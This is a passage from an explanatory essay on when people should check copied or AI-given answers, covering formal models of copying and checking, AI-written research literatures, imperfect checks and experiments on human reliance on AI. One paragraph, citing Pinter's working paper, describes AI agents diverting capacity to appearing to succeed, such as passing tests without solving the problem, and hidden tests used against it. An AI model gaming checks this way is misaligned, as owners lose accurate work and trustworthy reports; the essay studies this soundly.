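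Le could predict much of this for models that started from scratch each time. Le measured how much knowledge fresh text and copying passed on in the unchanging world, then put in the rate of change without fitting anything else. For people mentioned a moderate number of times, the predicted accuracy was off by about two percentage points on average. The method failed for the people mentioned most often and worked poorly for models that continued from earlier ones. This gap matters because developers may well build new models on old ones.

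The running example also assumes a much better learner than OPT-125m. With 30% fresh text and a 0.05 chance of change, the formula for perfect copying gives an accuracy of 85%, while the restarted models reached only 20%. Most of this shortfall existed before anyone moved, so it came from facts that the models failed to learn or copy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying makes outdated answers accumulate, but weak evidence of what fraction of fresh text a large modern system would need.

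Much larger models also have trouble with recent changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested twelve models on medical advice that had been reversed. All of them did nearly perfectly when the reversal was old, but on recent reversals GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. The recent questions may have been harder, and newer models now exist. Looking things up also introduced errors. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly without help, but got 74 of them wrong when it read a single outdated document.

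In tests on four open models, adding dates to the question and the document helped only a little. The largest models switched to the current answer almost every time if the text made clear exactly when the old advice had stopped applying.

An outdated answer also looks the same as a current one. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models who held various posts. One still named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, years after he had left. Standard measures of a model's uncertainty were hardly better than chance at detecting whether a fact had changed since training. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity did much better, so developers might be able to warn users that an answer needs checking, though somebody would still have to find the current answer.

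Le's experiments don't test how people choose between finding out and asking, because Le fixed the share of fresh text in advance. Nothing shows that real people would settle at the level of checking where the AI is right with probability 1 − *c*. Kameda and Nakanishi's students searched less when they could copy one another, but they were copying a few classmates in a game where they soon learned who had been right. Le suggests looking at deployed systems instead. If the model is correct, AI answers should get worse first in fields where facts change quickly, and systems whose users often check should stay more reliable in the long run.

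## The share that would serve people best

The equilibrium share is too low, because people who find out get nothing from those who copy them. If one more person switched from copying to finding out at the running example's equilibrium, her own payoff would stay at 0.70. But in the long run her answers would add about 1.5 per generation to other people's combined payoffs, five times the effort she puts into finding out.

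The shortage can be even worse when evidence is unreliable. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of economic models, describes people who decide one after another. Each sees what earlier people chose and may pay for evidence of their own. Once the first person has paid, the second does better to imitate. The third knows that the second learned nothing new and so imitates too, as does everyone after. The whole group ends up relying on one person's evidence, which may be wrong.

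### Deriving the best share

As before, let *h* be the share of people who find out, and suppose that machines write none of the training text. A copied answer, whether from a neighbour or from an AI that repeats its training text in proportion, is right with probability (1 − *u*)*h* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*). Adding the people who found out for themselves, who are all right, gives the share of the whole population that is right:

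*h* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*).

The mean payoff is this share minus what the population spends on finding out:

*h* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*) − *ch*.

The first part rises steeply when few people find out and then flattens, while spending rises at the same rate throughout. The mean therefore peaks where one more person finding out adds exactly *c* to the share of right answers:

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)*h*)<sup>2</sup> = *c*.

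Solving for *h* gives the best share, which differs from the equilibrium share only by a square root:

- Equilibrium share: (*u*/*c* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)
- Best share: (√(*u*/*c*) − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

Copying persists only if *u* is smaller than *c*, so *u*/*c* is below 1 and its square root is larger than *u*/*c* itself. The best share is therefore always above the equilibrium share. With *c* = 0.3 the formulas give:

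| Rate of change (*u*) | Equilibrium share | Best share | Mean payoff at equilibrium | Mean payoff at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 6% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 17% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 12% | 38% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 53% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 58% | 77% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the running example, three times as many people should find out for themselves as actually do. Copied answers would then be right 88% of the time instead of 70%. But a copier would get 0.88 while someone who finds out would still get 0.70, so people would switch to copying until the share who find out fell back to 12%.

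The same gap appears in Rogers' graph of his much harsher world. By the same formulas, that population settles with 56% copying, although its mean fitness peaks when only 29% do. Mean fitness is only slightly higher at the peak, 1.115 compared with 1.100 where the population settles, because facts in that world change almost as fast as anyone can use them.

The best share varies by subject, from 6% to 100% in the table, and also depends on how hard it is to find things out. If finding out lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 and facts change with probability 0.05, about 5% of people do it and 28% should, which would raise the mean payoff from 0.50 to 0.75. If it lowers the payoff by only 0.1, 47% do it and 69% should, but the mean would rise by just 0.01. Extra effort therefore helps most on questions that are hard to settle and have long-lasting answers, which are also the questions that the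 fewest people investigate for themselves.

Raising the share above its equilibrium matters much more than finding the exact best share. In the running example, going from 12% to 20% achieves two-thirds of the possible gain, and any share between 25% and 55% brings the mean to at least 0.79.

Two of Le's changes to the model also affect the best share. Machine-written training text does not change the mean payoff at equilibrium, but it lowers the highest mean a population can achieve. If machines write 30% of the text, the best share rises to 44%, with a mean payoff of 0.79. If they write 60%, the best share is 57%, with a mean payoff of 0.75. When people differ in how hard they find it to learn for themselves, the equilibrium is closer to the best outcome, because those who find it easiest already do it. Suppose that learning for themselves reduces people's payoffs by amounts spread evenly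 between 0 and 0.6, and that there is no machine-written text. Then 27% learn for themselves at equilibrium and the best share is 42%, but reaching it would raise the mean payoff only from 0.86 to 0.88.

### The best share of checkers

What checkers write helps later users too, so fewer people usually check the AI's answers than would be best. The same method gives the share of users who should check:

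| Cost of a check (*c*<sub>v</sub>) | Share who check at equilibrium | Best share | Mean payoff at equilibrium | Mean payoff at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 99% | 0.929 | 0.935 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 69% | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 47% | 0.714 | 0.838 |
| 0.25 | none | 41% | 0.700 | 0.816 |

When a check takes 0.05 off the checker's payoff, the population would do best if nearly everyone checked. A third of people don't, but this lowers the mean by less than 0.01. When a check takes off 0.25, nobody checks voluntarily, although the population would do best if about two-fifths did. Persuading people to check is therefore most useful when the deduction is fairly large. Reducing the deduction helps even more. Cutting it from 0.20 to 0.05 raises the equilibrium mean from 0.71 to 0.93, and nobody has to act against their own interest.

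### Does the share matter, or the number?

These percentages all assume that people copy someone at random or ask an AI that repeats claims in proportion to how often they appear in its training text. Under that assumption, if a million people each write down what they believe about a fact, one person's discovery has a millionth of the influence on what others learn.

With a recall list, by contrast, a few officials add a batch of morels and everyone who consults the list gets the new answer. If all copiers used a source like this, one person checking each fact would be enough in each generation, and in a population of a million the mean payoff would be almost 1. The best share of checkers would shrink towards zero as the population grew.

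The amount of work would then depend on how many facts there are. Suppose a field has 4,000 facts, and 5% of them change each generation. Somebody has to find 200 new answers, and if nobody knows which answers have changed, somebody has to check all 4,000. The work is the same whether a thousand people rely on the answers or a billion.

People may divide the work in this way without anyone organising it. In the economic model in *The Law of the Few*, people can collect information themselves or invest in connections with others who do. Everyone starts out identical, yet in every strict equilibrium (one where anybody who switched would do worse) a very small group collects information and the rest connect to it.

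A very small share of people finding out for themselves can accompany either a good outcome or a bad one. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) model people who see a sample of earlier choices, without knowing how old they are, and then decide whether to go to the trouble of getting evidence themselves. If that evidence is perfect and the world rarely changes, people end up no better off than if they had never seen anyone else's choices. This is Rogers' result, and it holds even if people see many earlier choices instead of copying a single person. Yet a planner who could tell everybody what to do would come close to the best possible outcome with only a "negligible fraction" of people finding out for themselves.

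The running formulas give the same result. If facts change with probability 0.0001, the best share is only 1.8% and gives a mean of 0.99. That is nearly eighty times the equilibrium share, which is about one person in 4,300 and gives a mean of 0.70.

### What 300 checks can establish

People who publish their checks can also show everyone else whether an AI deserves their trust. Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all right is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%, and it would be even lower if the error rate were higher. So if checkers test 300 random answers and find no error, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, however many people use the AI.

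Medical researchers use the same reasoning for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states it as the *rule of three*: if none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*, when *n* is above 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in medical journals back to 1975 and describes its use under drug regulations. It also warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw look more common than it is. The 1% is likewise an upper limit, and the AI may be much better than that.

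If checkers find one wrong answer in 300, the ceiling on the error rate rises to about 1.6%. They would need to check about 470 answers and find no more than one error to get it below 1%.

A sample of this kind measures errors but doesn't correct them, so if the AI does badly, somebody still has to find the right answers. Nearly everyone can rely on the AI if it does well, but only under several conditions.

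Rare errors must not be disastrous. An error rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong answers in a million, which could mean 10,000 poisonings if the question is whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, 300 checks will find no mistakes 97% of the time. Ruling out that error rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 checks that find no mistakes.

The facts must also stay the same for as long as people rely on the result. In the running example, an AI that passes without an error and is then not updated is wrong about 5% of the facts one generation later. Even if facts change with a probability of 0.01 per generation, the AI's error rate reaches the full 1% in a single generation. Somebody therefore has to repeat the checks, more often in subjects that change quickly.

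Most checks by ordinary users would not count toward the sample, because users don't choose answers at random. They check what looks odd, what matters to them or what they can easily look up. Three hundred checks on popular questions are also weak evidence about obscure ones. The rule of three can be applied to each field separately, but each field would need its own 300 checks, or 6,000 for twenty fields.

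Finally, checkers have to publish what they find, including the failures. Without shared results, a million users who each wanted assurance would have to make 300 million checks between them. Publishing selectively would be worse than publishing nothing. Suppose a hundred teams each test 300 answers from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. About five teams will find no errors by luck, and if only those five publish, the AI will look more reliable than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, since a careless checker can miss errors.

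### When AI-written papers outvote the rest

A fixed number of checks is not enough when a source reports the majority answer. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, considers readers who ask an AI to summarise the scientific literature on a yes-or-no question. Some papers result from careful work, and each of these is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The rest adopt one AI's answer, so they are either all right or all wrong. The summary reports the answer that most papers give.

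Suppose that *q* is 0.8, that there are 100 careful papers, and that the AI is wrong. About 80 careful papers give the right answer and 20 the wrong one. If there are also 60 AI-written papers, the vote is tied at 80 to 80. With fewer, the summary is right, and with more, it repeats the AI's mistake. The limit is therefore 60 papers in 160, or 37.5%. In general, a summary of a large literature stays right when the AI is wrong only if the AI-written share is below

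1 − 1/(2*q*).

This is 17% if careful papers are right 60% of the time, and it can never exceed 50%. Writing more careful papers helps only if AI-written papers don't multiply as fast. With 1,000 careful papers, 600 AI-written ones produce the same tie.

As with the fresh fraction, the source of a paper's answer matters, not who typed the text. If only half of AI-written papers use the AI's answer, and the rest give answers their authors reached on their own as reliably as careful authors do, the limit doubles to 75%.

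If writing papers takes less effort, a literature can pass the limit even if no more authors start copying the AI. Suppose 30% of authors copy it. They write more papers than the others because they skip the independent work, which takes as much effort as before in this model. If writing a paper takes ten times as much effort as the independent work behind it, they produce 32% of the literature. If the two take equal effort, they produce 46%, and the summary fails whenever the AI does.

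AI reviewers lower the limit further if they tend to reject papers that contradict their own answer, because those papers are correct when the AI is wrong. With *q* = 0.8, the limit falls from 37.5% to 17% if a reviewer accepts every paper that matches its answer but only half of those that contradict it. If it accepts less than a quarter of the papers that contradict it, the summary repeats the AI's error even when no paper is AI-written. Kuhle's simplest remedy is for summaries to draw on preprints, which no reviewer has filtered.

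A summary could also give AI-written papers less weight. If they make up 90% of the literature, each must get less than a fifteenth of the weight given to a careful paper, and somebody has to be able to tell the two kinds apart.

Kuhle's majority rule is a simplification. A summary that weighed the quality of the evidence might do better, and one that leaned towards the AI's own answer would do worse. Some evidence supports the assumption that papers written with AI share their mistakes. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Papers written with several AIs would therefore be less dangerous than papers written with one, but still far from independent.

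Readers could catch these errors by checking papers, but they have limited time. In another part of the model, they judge each paper by its author's reputation, the chance that the paper is right. They ignore papers by authors of low reputation, trust those by authors of high reputation and check the ones in between. As writing takes less effort and papers multiply, the number that readers can check stays the same, so the share they check falls towards zero. If using a wrong result does twice as much harm as a right one does good, readers end up trusting every author who is right more than two-thirds of the time and ignoring the rest. Tools that make checking easier reverse this only if the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing.

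### Giving people a reason to check

A reward for finding out facts could move people from the equilibrium share to the best share. In the running example, the reward would have to be about 0.18 per fact, the difference at the best share between the payoff of a copier and that of someone who finds out. If everyone contributed equally to the reward, each person would give 0.07 and end up with 0.81. Developers could instead make AI advice less precise so that people gain more by finding out, but everyone who relied on the AI would then get worse answers. A reward avoids this, but whoever gives it must be able to tell finding out from copying.

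Employers face a similar problem when their staff use AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, pass on an AI's result unchecked, or check the AI's result for errors. Workers choose whatever suits them best, but the employer usually has more to lose from a mistake.

In the paper's main numerical example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Getting it right rather than wrong is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. When the worker does the task by hand, the employer also loses three-tenths of the value of that effort. Passing on unchecked AI work lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 on average. If that saves the worker effort worth 2, the worker comes out 0.6 ahead, so the choice is rational even for a worker who judges the AI's accuracy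 correctly. The employer loses 2.6 on average through the extra mistakes and saves 0.6 on effort, so ends up 2.0 worse off.

Workers who are good at spotting errors will check the AI's work, and both they and their employer can then gain from using it. Those who are bad at it gain too little from checking to bother. A small difference in this skill can switch a worker from doing the whole task by hand to giving all of it to the AI. A better AI can also leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who loses only 0.7 by not checking will hand over even a task that takes effort worth 1. If that worker is bad at spotting errors, the employer ends up 1.0 worse off than when the worker did the task by hand.

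Paying workers to check reduces the problem. In the example, if a reward covers a fifth of the cost of checking, the skill level at which workers who use the AI start to check falls by a fifth. Huang and colleagues find that more workers then check and fewer harm their employer, although the effect varies with ability. Giving workers a larger stake in the result has more mixed effects, because the employer gives up part of every success, including successes it would have had anyway. Rewards for checking also require the employer to observe whether workers really check, but software can record only that someone opened a reference, not that they understood it.

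The paper applies the model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays and uses one clinician as an illustration. With the AI's help, this clinician took about a third less time per case but matched the experts on 15 of 38 cases, compared with 17 without it. The AI alone matched them on 14. The model predicts this pattern for someone who checks too little, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of their theory.

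Researchers already do a good deal of checking that earns them no reward. They test steps in proofs, run published code and notice unfair comparisons, but they keep the results in private notes. In *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, Zong and Zhang (2026) propose a shared record of these checks. Each entry would state the claim checked, the version of the paper, the method and the result. Other researchers could cite the entry, so checkers would earn credit much as authors do.

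The record would distinguish eight levels of checking. The lowest is a note that a paper is relevant to some topic. Higher levels include checking a single claim, auditing a whole proof or method, running the code, reproducing the analysis and repeating the study with new evidence. At the highest level, somebody has successfully used the result. The levels are meant to keep many shallow endorsements from outweighing one thorough audit. Checkers would also record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, so that they don't copy one another.

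A priority score would direct people to neglected work. It multiplies the checker's suitability for the task and independence by the claim's uncertainty, importance and neglect, and by how much a check of that depth would add. It then divides the product by the expected cost. Checkers who share a laboratory or an AI model with earlier checkers count as less independent, which addresses the shared errors in Kuhle's model.

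If it worked, such a record would let everyone rely on one person's check, so the number of checks would matter more than the share of people making them. Zong and Zhang have not tested it, and they acknowledge that people could flood it with plausible but worthless papers, which might gain respectability just by being listed. The priority score also sends checkers to the most doubtful claims, so their results would not show how often the literature is wrong overall. To use the rule of three, somebody would have to check a random sample as well.

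But more checking is not always better. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to merely appearing to succeed, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes this less rewarding for the agent.

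Owners don't necessarily verify too little. Each owner decides how much to verify on the assumption that wages will stay the same. When all firms verify more, useful production grows, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Useful AI work then becomes less profitable, so agents divert more capacity than the owners had expected. If diversion posed no danger to other firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would leave people better off. If diversion can also cause losses across the economy, verification has a benefit that individual owners ignore, and the same cut could leave people better or worse off.

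This is consistent with the square-root formula, because verification here keeps a firm's own AI agent on task and produces no answer that anybody else can copy. The main reason that people in Rogers' model find out too little for themselves is therefore absent. Even so, firms in Pinter's one-sector model spend too much on AI capacity and too little on verification. If they all moved a little money to verification, useful output would hardly change at first, but agents would divert less and the risk of a common loss would fall.

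## When checks miss errors or reject right answers

The critical learner never misjudged a copy, and neither did the people who checked the AI in Le's model. Real checks can pass wrong answers or reject right ones. A shopper who consults last week's recall list may accept a packet of morels that officials have since added. Another may misread a batch number and throw away a safe packet. In the running example, the second mistake only wastes effort, because anyone who rejects an answer then finds the right one. It does more damage when the search for the right answer can also fail.

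### When checking raises accuracy

Suppose a source is right with probability *a*, and a person working alone is right with probability *p*. A check passes a wrong answer with probability *m* and rejects a right one with probability *r*. A person who checks keeps the answers that pass and works out the rest alone.

Checking helps if the source was wrong, the check caught the error and the person's own attempt succeeded, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)*p*. It does harm if the source was right, the check rejected the answer and the person's own attempt failed, which has probability *ar*(1 − *p*). So checking raises accuracy only if

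(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)*p* > *ar*(1 − *p*).

Take someone who is right 70% of the time alone, misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. By calculation, this is what their checking does to 10,000 answers:

| Accuracy of the source | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 980 | 240 | 87.4% |
| 95% | 245 | 285 | 94.6% |
| 99% | 49 | 297 | 96.5% |

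The person checks equally carefully in every row, but a better source leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly reject. When the source is right more than 94.2% of the time, checking adds more errors than it removes. With a source that is right 99% of the time, the person who checks is wrong about three and a half times as often as someone who trusts it without checking.

The condition is easier to interpret as odds:

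*a*/(1 − *a*) < [(1 − *m*)/*r*] × [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The left side is the odds that the source is right. The first factor on the right measures how well the check tells wrong answers from right ones. Here it is 7, because the check is seven times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The second factor is the odds that the person's own attempt succeeds, here 7 to 3. For someone who rejects answers at random, the first factor is 1, so they improve on the source only if they are more accurate than it. Someone less accurate than the source can improve on it only if their check discriminates well enough. If the source is right 99% of the time, the person in the table would have to reject no more than about one right answer in sixty to improve on it.

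Poor checks also benefit the person making them less. If the source is right 80% of the time and working out an answer takes 0.3 off the payoff, a perfect check is worth making only when it takes off less than 0.08. The imperfect check in the table is worth making only when it takes off less than 0.008, because false alarms cancel most of the benefit.

All this assumes that people do equally well on the questions the source gets wrong and the ones it gets right. But the same questions are often hard for both. If the person in the first row still averages 70% but is right on only 40% of the questions the source gets wrong, checking adds 3.8 percentage points instead of 7.4. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap, along with people's tendency to treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when they and the AI rely on the same information. Someone who checks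 a chatbot against an article they both learned from may feel reassured, even though the article isn't independent evidence.

### Noticing change when the source is usually right

Some people should keep checking even when the source is right more than 94.2% of the time. At the running example's rate of change, an AI's accuracy falls from 99% to 94.05% after one generation without an update, just low enough for the imperfect check to help again.

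Even careless checking keeps a population from losing its knowledge. Suppose everyone checks as in the table, and the source only repeats what people believe. In the long run, 90% of people are right, compared with 98% if checks were perfect and nobody if there were no checks. The source itself is right 86% of the time, so checking it still helps. A source can become accurate enough for these checks to do harm only if it has some further advantage, such as combining many independent answers or finding things out for itself.

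With such a source, people can report a doubt without acting on it. When the AI is right 99% of the time, a single objection from the person in the table is justified only about 7% of the time, so overriding the AI on that basis is usually a mistake. But if ten such people check the same answer independently, at least five will object 95% of the time when the answer is wrong, and only about one time in 600 when it is right. When at least five object, the AI is wrong about 85% of the time, so it makes sense for somebody to investigate properly.

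A group that shares its checks can therefore still detect a change, even when each check is too unreliable to guide one person. Sharing works much less well if all ten people consult the same outdated page.

### Recipes that a personal test would spoil

The best argument for leaving a copied answer alone comes from the study of cultural evolution. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the solids from the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and stomach trouble that would reveal the poison, but enough cyanide can remain to cause goitre and nerve damage years later.

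A cook who tried the shortcut would find that the food tasted good, nobody fell ill and she had saved days of work. She would have reason to conclude that most of the traditional steps were unnecessary, and she could not connect the shortcut with an illness that appeared years later. In the terms of the condition, *r* is high and *p* is low. Suppose 90% of cooks have inherited a safe recipe, half of them reject it as needlessly long, and only one in ten of those who reject it finds another safe method. The share of cooks with a safe recipe then falls to about half.

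Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that much human knowledge is like this. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid several kinds of fish that often contain toxins. The women share the same taboos but explain them in quite different ways, so the custom protects them without their knowing how. Children seem ready to learn this way. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some visibly pointless steps, children copy all of them, while chimpanzees skip the pointless ones. Skipping steps that look pointless works better with the box but would be dangerous with manioc.

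In Boyd and colleagues' models, selection can favour people who follow common practice even when their own observations suggest something else. This happens when most people can't solve the problem alone and the environment doesn't vary too much.

Boyd and colleagues also point out that people who adopt customs without understanding them will adopt harmful ones too, unless the harm is obvious. Copying prestigious people usually spreads useful habits, but it may also explain why some people risk their lives to climb icy mountains. Henrich recounts that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem there hundreds of years later. Because the poisoning is delayed, the harm of a short recipe in Africa is as hard to see as the value of the long one in Colombia.

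So an answer is no more or less likely to be right because nobody can explain it. The reason to trust the Tukanoan recipe is its history, in which people repeatedly copied those whose families did well. A chatbot passes on the benefit of that history if it repeats such a recipe accurately, but not if it suggests a quicker one of its own, however confident it sounds. The cook can't tell the two apart by taste. A long history is also a weak reason to trust anything that changes quickly, such as a recall list.

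### Who checks, and when

Experiments on people using AI give rough values for *m* and *r*, and show whether people check at all. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* reported low rates of opening references, but it studied only 12 undergraduates, so it is a weak guide to the public. The low rates are more surprising because the students had been asked to judge whether the answers were accurate.

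*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a larger experiment that recorded which web pages people opened. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could search the web with one click and earned a small bonus for each right answer.

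Of the participants, 82 looked at sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they looked, although people who generally trusted chatbots looked less. Checking was thus mostly a personal habit. Habitual checkers waste effort when the AI is right, but they may be useful to a population because they keep checking even after the AI has been right for a while.

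Checking didn't necessarily help in this experiment. People who opened more web pages were no more accurate, though those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results were confusing and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading results, so a web search could easily confirm the error. Answers can also change. The published answer to one question, which country has the most forest per person, changed from Suriname to Guyana after the experiment ended.

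An AI can help people choose which answers to check by showing where it is unsure. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no such signals checked right and wrong answers at similar rates. When the system showed its uncertainty about each answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. When it showed its uncertainty about each relation stated in an answer, they clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Marking uncertainty on each word fragment made no clear difference. Even with the signals that helped, people left many wrong answers unchecked.

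### Who catches the errors

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which people worked on seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Some people could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which the experimenters had instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

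The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers and overrode 7.3% of its right ones.

These figures can serve as *m* and *r*, and 45.8% as *p*. With these values, such overriding raises accuracy only if the assistant is right less than about 70% of the time. The estimate is rough because people who override an assistant may be better at puzzles than average. The puzzles also mislead people in the same way as the planted errors, so users may look more gullible than they are on ordinary questions.

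Having the assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar result among clinicians using a decision aid to diagnose autism. They were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not track the aid's accuracy either, which makes confidence a poor signal of when to check.

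In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, the share of right answers fell from 46.9% with no time limit to 32.6% with one. Among frequent users of the assistant, it fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. When the assistant was right, hurried frequent users still did much better than unhurried people without it. There was no reliable evidence that the time limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad. They followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice with or without the limit.

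The third experiment is more encouraging. Half of its 450 participants earned money for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. When they asked for an answer and it was wrong, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers. Applying the condition to each group's results shows that overriding raises accuracy until the source is about 91% accurate with rewards and feedback, but only until it is about 54% accurate without them. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Outside the laboratory, money is easier to supply than immediate feedback, which in the case of manioc is impossible because the effects take years to appear.

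Experts make these mistakes too. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

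### When supporting evidence misleads

Developers often attach sources or explanations to an AI's answers to make checking easier, but whether this helps depends on what they attach. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares giving people the original document, selected passages from it, or an explanation by a language model. With the explanation, people accepted more answers and missed more errors, though they didn't report trusting it more than the other materials. An explanation gives readers a recommended verdict instead of a document to check the answer against.

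Real sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

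Whether physicians accepted the AI's answer depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported it. When they had initially been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no passage seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if one did. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without. Looking for support usually served them well, because the AI was right much more often when its sources supported it. But it also made the AI's errors harder to reject when a passage seemed to support them. The fall from 92% to 35% is a rough measure of the effect of the citations themselves, because there were few cases and the questions with apparent support for a wrong answer may have been harder.

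### When the AI does better alone

The counts that Chanda and colleagues publish can also be used to calculate how the AI would have done alone. It was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%, about five percentage points better than the physicians did with its help. They corrected 31 of its 92 errors but ended up wrong in 67 of the cases where it had been right, mostly by keeping a wrong answer of their own. Still, 37 of the 46 physicians did better with the AI than without it.

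Earlier studies found the same pattern. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial published in 2026 found that AI clearly improved physicians' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

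Gullibility does not fully explain these results. A systematic review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) finds that people reject good advice from AI systems more often than they accept bad advice. Because the better systems give far more good advice than bad, even a modest tendency to reject good advice can cause more errors than people prevent by catching bad advice. A campaign to make users more sceptical could therefore lower accuracy unless it also made them better at telling which answers to doubt.

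People checking an AI's work can sometimes do better than either would alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit, where reviewers had to decide whether each case met a series of requirements. Reviewers working alone were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. Those who had its help caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than both the AI and the unaided reviewers. One likely reason is that they could compare each recommendation with the case documents, which is a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones than a physician's memory or a hunch about a puzzle.

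Experiments with planted errors may also exaggerate how readily people defer at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a clinical trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who had received none, which suggests that they didn't just copy the assessment. But this doesn't show that they would have caught the chatbot's errors, because physicians who ignored the assessments would have written similar notes.

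### Twice the code and no more reverts

Programming offers a much longer record of what happens to checking when AI output grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output by the number of *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

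Output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also became larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. In their more cautious estimate, he and his colleagues attribute a rise of roughly 50% to AI, since other things changed at the company too. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

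Human checking did not keep up:

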